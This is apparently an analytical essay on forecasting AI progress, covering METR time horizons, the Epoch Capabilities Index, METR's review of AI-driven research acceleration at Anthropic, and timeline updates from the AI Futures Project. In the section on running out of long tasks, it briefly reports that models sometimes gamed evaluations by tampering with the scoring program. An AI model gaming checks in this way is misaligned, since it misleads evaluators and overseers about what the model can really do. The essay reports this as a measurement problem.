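Other predictions can't be checked yet. In January 2025 LeCun predicted that within five years nobody would use language models as the central part of an AI system. Marcus has bet Miles Brundage, whose AlphaGo forecast was right, that AI will not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include learning a new video game within hours and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Astra's result makes the first look fairly easy but has little bearing on the second.

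*Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats Chollet's remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing the field into language models. This claim can't be tested, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the field had done something else. The claim that language models alone will never reach AGI is also hard to test, because the leading systems already combine a language model with reinforcement learning, tools and external memory. If such a system becomes generally intelligent, LeCun could say that it was no longer just a language model and his opponents could say that it still was, so both sides would have to agree beforehand on which systems count.

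## The length of tasks that AI systems can complete

Exam and puzzle scores mean little outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposes rating a model instead by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. METR thought this suited current AI systems because they seemed to fail more from being unable to string many steps together than from lacking a particular skill.

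Most people know roughly what a week or a year of work is, so a trend in hours is easy to extend to a familiar amount of work. Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing from the measure, but notes in *Against the METR graph* that the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which works like this:

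1. METR pays professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would.
2. The model attempts each task six times with suitable tools, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
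4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. METR also reports the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which one can write as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b),

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These two points imply that b is about 0.58, so each doubling in length cuts the model's odds of success by about a third. It would complete about 40% of ten-hour tasks.

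The same curve puts the model's 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But the figure helps explain why Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all.

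A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer rather than to someone who already knows the project.

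### From four minutes to sixteen hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR added an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
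| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR first reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It revised its tasks in January 2026, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the new version to give a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 162 to 223 days) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161 days). For models released since 2024, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days. The horizon grows less than fourfold a year at the slowest of these rates and about seventeenfold at the fastest.

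All three periods end with the same models, so the measurements are not independent. The measurement for the period since 2024 uses the fewest models and depends most on the newest ones, whose horizons are the least certain. In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction shortened recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

The growth also depends on compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in horizons and additional compute for the rest. On that estimate, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about nine months if compute stopped growing, even if researchers kept improving algorithms at the same rate without more compute for their experiments.

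### When the trend would reach a work-year

Extending the trend to a date requires the same formula as for compute. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 167 times Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours. This is log₂(167), or about 7.4, doublings away. The table shows the wait from February 2026, in months:

| Task length | Doublings | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 1.7 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
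| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 11 | 15 | 27 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 22 | 30 | 52 |

The horizon would therefore reach a work-year in late 2027, summer 2028 or mid-2030. The first row can already be roughly checked. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a work-week. OpenAI began to release Astra in September 2026, seven months after Opus 4.6, and this timing matches a four-month doubling time. But METR had changed its tasks again between the two models, so their horizons are not strictly comparable.

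The starting point is uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, reaching a work-year would take 35 months from the low end and 20 from the high end. Requiring more reliability makes a bigger difference. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at one hour, which is eleven doublings short of a work-year. Those doublings would take 44 months at the four-month rate and 77 at the seven-month rate, so the slowest of these estimates falls in 2032.

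*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes similar projections and estimates their uncertainty by redrawing the sample of models 10,000 times. It warns that the resulting ranges leave out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks, and calls its projected dates an extrapolation rather than a forecast.

### What length would amount to superintelligence

A model with a 2,000-hour horizon would complete about half of the well-defined software projects that take a competent newcomer a year. Such a model would be remarkable, but it need not be better than the best programmers, and it might be poor at everything else. METR's scale can't measure how far a model exceeds people, because its unit is the time a person needs, and a task that nobody can complete has no such time. Adding up the work of many people doesn't help, since METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks.

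Forecasters therefore use the horizon to estimate when recursive self-improvement could begin, but they have to judge how long the horizon must be. Todd thought the horizons of Opus 4.6 should let researchers automate less than half of their work, because research is messier than METR's tasks.

Many people also expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, according to Todd. On this view, a system that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a work-year after 22 months instead of 30, and would become infinite after 40. But an infinite horizon would only mean that the system could complete tasks of this kind of any length that a person can, which is closer to AGI than to superintelligence.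 A reader of Todd's essay replied that junior programmers who can handle tasks lasting several weeks are not automatically as good as senior ones at leading a project for years. That is a good reason to doubt that long tasks require only more of the same skill.

Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an AI agent has something like a half-life, with the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If so, a model that completes half of 12-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour ones. To complete half of 2,000-hour tasks, it would have to make fatal mistakes 167 times less often. Ord later changed his mind because agents seemed to fail less often as a task went on.

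*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that horizon curves can't show whether agents become steadier during long projects. If a model's failure rate stays constant during each task but is much higher on some tasks than on others, then after a few hours it will have failed most of the tasks that suit it badly, and the remaining ones will mostly be those that suit it well. Its average failure rate will fall even though it hasn't become steadier on any task. GPT-5 always completed some tasks and never completed others, which is consistent with this explanation. Researchers would need repeated runs on the same tasks to find out whether agents do become steadier.

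### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters who don't want to depend on METR's tasks often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score based on many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' method treats a benchmark result as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a(C − D) is 2, it scores 88%, and if it is −2, it scores 12%.

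A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit the known results. This method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If GPT-4 and o1 were both tested on an old benchmark, and o1 and GPT-5 were both tested on a new one, the method can place GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

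The best score has risen in a fairly straight line. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian report on OpenAI's figures for November 2026, puts the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's index and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

Ho and colleagues also found a formula that converts capability into a METR horizon. On their original scale,

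horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The formula gives a horizon of just under 4 minutes for GPT-4, which has a capability score of 1.60, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, which scores 2.65. Both are close to METR's figures. The researchers fitted the formula to about 60% of the models for which METR had measured a horizon and tested it on the rest. In October 2025 they extended the capability trend by three years and got a score of about 4.4, which the formula converts to about 1,900 hours, almost a work-year. This agrees well with METR's four-month trend but isn't independent support for it, because they fitted the formula to METR's horizons.

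A straight line on the ECI doesn't prove that progress is steady either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. A one-point rise may be a small improvement at one level and an enormous one at another, and a different reasonable scale could turn the line into a curve.

### Eight curves for the same progress

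Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming.

Epoch AI compared eight curves. One was a single straight line, one used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and one was a line that could bend at one point. The other five became steadily steeper. The most extreme was a hyperbola,

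y = a + b / (t₀ − t),

which becomes infinite at time t₀, so people sometimes call it a singularity. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data only and measured how well it predicted the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a better test for forecasters than asking which curve passes closest to all the points, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly.

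Progress on the first three measures was clearly faster than a single straight line would allow. The pair of lines gave the best predictions overall, with reasoning models starting higher than the others and then improving two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change in the trend would have been hard to detect.

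*Think Fast* (2026) estimated time horizons for models that had to answer without written-out reasoning, and found doubling times of 246 to 387 days, depending on the field. The individual estimates are noisy, but these doubling times are far longer than in METR's recent trend, which supports the idea that written-out reasoning matters.

Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate, because on each of the three measures several of the steepening curves also predicted well. An example shows why a steady trend and a singularity are hard to tell apart. Suppose the horizon doubles three times a year in one model of progress, and 72 / (6 − t) − 12 times in t years in another. Both models give six doublings after two years, and until then they never differ by more than a factor of about 1.5, whereas METR's interval for Opus 4.6 alone covered a factor of thirteen. After three years the first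 model gives nine doublings and the second twelve. After six years the first gives eighteen and the second gives infinitely many.

METR had made a similar comparison in 2025, with models released from 2019 to March of that year. A constant doubling time fitted the data much better than a hyperbola. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve, because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. But the first half of an S-curve looks exponential, so the data available in 2025 could not have shown where growth would level off.

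In spring 2026, Todd used the relationship between METR's horizons and Anthropic's version of the ECI to predict that Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of about six hours, which would have meant six months of progress in two months. METR's figure was about four hours. The difference is roughly two months of progress if horizons double every four months, so Mythos was ahead by less than he had expected.

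Forecasts have also been too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, predicted how much AI time horizons on software tasks would grow that year. By February, her forecasts already seemed much too conservative to her, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

### Running out of long tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails at some of the tasks. When it released its revised task set in January 2026, it warned that the latest models failed at relatively few of them. The longest took about 30 hours. A model that completes nearly all the tasks might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, and METR says its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, called the measurement for Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy".

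Cheating made the problem worse. A model can sometimes earn a passing score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the scoring program. METR searches for such runs and has several people review them. In June 2026 its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11, 71 or 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated, and it considered none of these figures robust. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, which amounts to over eighteen months of progress at the rate of one doubling every four months.

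The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that including failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount doesn't affect it. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time.

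A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's successors crossed the easier range first, taking 21 months to get from 4 minutes to 40. GPT-5 reached three hours eight months later. If Fithian is right, the recent acceleration may be larger than METR's chart suggests.

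### How much evidence there is

Fabricio Costa tried to build a forecast from the public record of AI progress and concluded in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) that the record did not support one without strong assumptions. He examined 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, and only seven had both an estimate of their training compute and a METR horizon. Companies had not disclosed enough to estimate the compute of most closed models, and none of the 35 open models in his sample had a horizon on METR's revised tasks. METR had measured some open models, including DeepSeek-R1, on its earlier version, so the gap partly reflects his choice of data. Still, seven systems are too few to show how much additional compute lengthens the horizon.

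Switching from METR's original tasks to the revised ones also changed the trend. Using the seven models that had a horizon on both versions, Costa found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A seven-month doubling time on the old tasks would therefore become less than six months on the new ones without any change in the models. He estimated that reliably detecting a 10% difference between two versions would take about 31 models.

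METR supplied 73% of the quantitative results in Costa's record, so many apparently separate findings share the same tasks and possible errors. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis doesn't remove this problem, because it also uses METR's data. The ECI is more independent because it combines results from many benchmarks, but forecasters lose some of that independence when they convert it back into METR's hours. Costa doesn't claim that forecasting is impossible, but he argues that forecasters who give a date should also state which version of the test it relies on and how much uncertainty comes from changing tests.

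### METR's new tasks

METR released a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued on some kinds of work. Faisal's article, again citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

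METR had to estimate how long the longest tasks would take people. Timing people on such tasks would soon become impractical. If three professionals each attempted the same 2,000-hour task, they would need a total of three person-years of paid work to produce one data point, and several new generations of models would appear before they finished.

The models did worse at tasks that required judgment. In one, they had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, they had to judge the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. A trend measured on tasks that a program can score may not hold for choosing a research direction.

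### Real work at OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the benchmark trends with data from inside AI companies. He estimated that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The 80% horizons that forecasters derive from the ECI were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

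Part of this gap was predictable. METR's testers are new to each project, while researchers at OpenAI know their own code and finish the same work much faster. Naam says METR expected this to make up to a tenfold difference, which leaves a factor of three or four to explain. METR also says that its tasks are tidier than real work and that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result from Epoch AI, where none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard for employees on samples of the organization's own work.

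Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. OpenAI's published success rates partly support him. Between March and the autumn, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to these rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. But it gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, because the odds of success improved more on the longer tasks. These estimates of the horizons are rough, since two points are barely enough to fit a curve and most of the horizons lie outside the range they cover.

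OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. The success rates understate the progress if staff assigned harder work, and overstate it if they learned which jobs suit the agents. The mix of tasks matters because the agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing the software that runs finished models.

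Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses an earlier chart of Naam's to argue against extrapolation, in reply to a critic who had inferred very short timelines from METR's horizons and the ECI. A supporter of the trends can answer that exponential growth soon makes up for a low starting point. As Naam partly concedes, a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or twenty months at one doubling every four months.

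That answer works only if the length of real tasks that agents can complete grows as quickly as it does for METR's tasks. The 80% horizon would have to double almost thirteen times to grow from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a work-year. Agents would get there in early 2031 if the horizon doubled every four months, and in 2034 if it doubled every seven. At the rate implied by OpenAI's two success rates, they would take decades, but a few months of data from one company are a poor basis for that forecast.

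## The speed-up measured inside Anthropic in 2026

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that the conditions that produced it will continue. Until recently, people did nearly all the work behind progress in AI, including thinking of new methods, writing the code and deciding which experiments to run. If AI systems take over this work, the speed of progress will depend on how good the systems already are, and a trend line fitted to the earlier years may be badly wrong.

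Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this change in stages. Between 2023 and 2025, people copied short pieces of code from chatbots. Then coding agents began to edit whole files. Today's agents run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic dates only as "20XX?", models would build and train their own successors. In November 2026, METR, which had measured time horizons from outside the companies, published an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic.

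### When better software speeds up research

Suppose that AI systems do all of a company's research and the company buys no more chips. If its software improves to get twice as much out of the same chips, the company can do twice as much research each month. But the next improvement will probably be harder to find, because researchers tend to use the easy ideas first. Whether progress speeds up depends on which of these effects is stronger.

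Forecasters often describe this with a number r, which is how many times software quality doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If r is 2, each doubling of quality takes about 1.4 times as much research as the one before. The company does research twice as fast by then, so the doubling takes only about 70% as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, and therefore twice as long. In general, each doubling lasts

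2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If the first takes a year, the next four look like this:

| Doubling of software quality | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 2 years |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 4 years |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 8 years |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 16 years |

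When r is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months. Some other limit would stop the process before then, but software might improve enormously first. When r is 0.5, progress slows even though AI does all the research.

The value of r is hard to measure. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used a middle value of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both outcomes. At 1.2 the acceleration would be gentle, with five doublings taking about 48 months instead of the 60 they take when r is 1.

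Real companies also buy more chips and still employ people, so progress can speed up when AI first takes over much of the work, even if r is below 1, and then settle at a new pace. This makes early evidence hard to interpret, because a company whose progress has just doubled in speed could be at the start of either the first column or the last.

### What METR measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

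METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with this conclusion.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

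Three of the models behind this figure were unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training finished between July and October. Anthropic had already given a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models. These newer models also made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, but people who follow only public releases could not have seen this.

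The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers possible errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean that Anthropic had barely sped up, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The range is wide partly because the index has no natural unit.

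The estimate also depends on the choice of starting period. METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have improved its models unusually slowly before late 2025. If its normal rate was a quarter higher than the one METR measured, the speed-up would be 1.5 instead of 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

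The index might also understate the change. METR says AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world, and some of the growth rates it examined had recently risen further. But AECI consists mostly of tasks with easily checked results, which reinforcement learning improves most. I therefore treat "about twice as fast" as a judgment supported by the index and by evidence that METR could not publish. The public data alone fit anything from a very small speed-up to a very large one.

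### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but that none of them explains why it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, it multiplies the pace by about 2^0.8, or 1.7.

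METR acknowledges that the 80% figure is a guess. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Employees' estimates of their own productivity were much higher. In informal Slack polls, those who used the best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted by clicking emoji, and METR treated the results as very weak evidence.

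Even if the employees were right, Anthropic would not improve its models twelve times as fast. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four of them spent on programming and six on waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. If the programming goes twelve times as fast, the project takes a little over six weeks, which is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if programming were instant, the project would still take six weeks. To speed it up much more, AI would have to choose better experiments or get the same information from fewer of them.

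The amount of code is a more objective measure, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it used to be, which is doubtful because AI systems often write more code than a person would for the same job. Kwa stresses that the conclusion is his own and that some of his colleagues disagree.

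METR had reason to expect a smaller speed-up. AI progress depends partly on compute, and research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so doubling the overall pace would take a remarkable increase in something else. The result is therefore surprising if correct, but outsiders also have reason to want to see the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz was more surprised by other people's surprise than by the result. He notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while in September Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5.

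People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds it up mainly by assisting them. METR concluded that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers saw "signs of life" that suggested to them that such contributions could come soon.

### The missing evidence

In return for giving METR access, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, the two things needed to estimate r.

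METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop progress within the next twelve months. This may be the report's most important finding for a forecaster, because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue. But METR is not confident in it. Its staff changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more detailed information, and a few of their requests for data were refused.

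The process also had some problems. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and improving its models. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his explanation of the redactions. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

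His argument is plausible, and commercial interest points the same way. In either case, outsiders have to trust METR "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. Anthropic's earlier public statements give them some reason to prefer METR's judgment to the company's. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on an employee survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

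Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in a private version was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

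The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. The company had committed to having stronger protections in place by the time AI doubled the pace at which its models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, although METR agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

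Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from an amendment to the company's share prospectus. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what its current models had done. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of Anthropic's research. But the announcement is partly a forecast, made with much better data than anyone outside the company has.

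### The AI Futures Project's dates before November

The AI Futures Project had tried to predict this kind of acceleration. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a company whose AI systems take over programming and then research during 2027, and superintelligence follows around the end of that year. Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared, and later in 2025 he moved it to about 2030.

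In August 2026 the dates were getting earlier again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI system so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. These were the dates by which each of them thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%:

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
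|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three said their dates had changed little since their previous update. They work together and use the same model, but Lifland's 90% date is forty years later than Kokotajlo's.

Their model had originally relied on METR's time horizons. They came to regard this as a serious weakness, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

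wait = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)),

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift of an automated coder and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 for today, 20 for an automated coder and five months for each doubling. This gives a wait of about 21 months, until May 2028. His overall forecast was six months earlier because it combined several methods.

As with other exponential extrapolations, getting U wrong changes the formula's date only a little. Today's uplift is a bigger problem because estimates of it differ widely. A METR study from earlier in 2026 found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's employees estimated an average uplift of 4. If we keep Kokotajlo's other numbers, the automated coder arrives in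 spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04 and in September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

In August, Lifland and his colleagues also judged that AI had been progressing about 70% to 90% as fast as their scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted.

### A superhuman researcher in 2027

Five days after METR's report, the group changed its forecasts substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. With an SAR, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had previously given an SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform the top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

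METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. The group calculated from it that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that *AI 2027* had placed five months later. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. They also point out that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress depends on more than researchers' work.

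The group used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive:

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
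| Use Tom Davidson's simple feedback model | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method concerns what researchers call taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. It extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line and does not assume that AI will speed it up any further. It gives two dates, depending on how it treats uncertainty about the model's parameters. The next three methods also leave out all or most of this feedback, so their authors think the dates could be too late. But the second method relies on employees' reports, which may be too optimistic.

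Davidson's model does include the feedback. It gives superintelligence in about a year if better software can keep speeding up research without more chips, which requires r to stay above 1 in the simple model above. Because this result assumes strong feedback, it shows how fast progress might be in that case but isn't evidence for the assumption.

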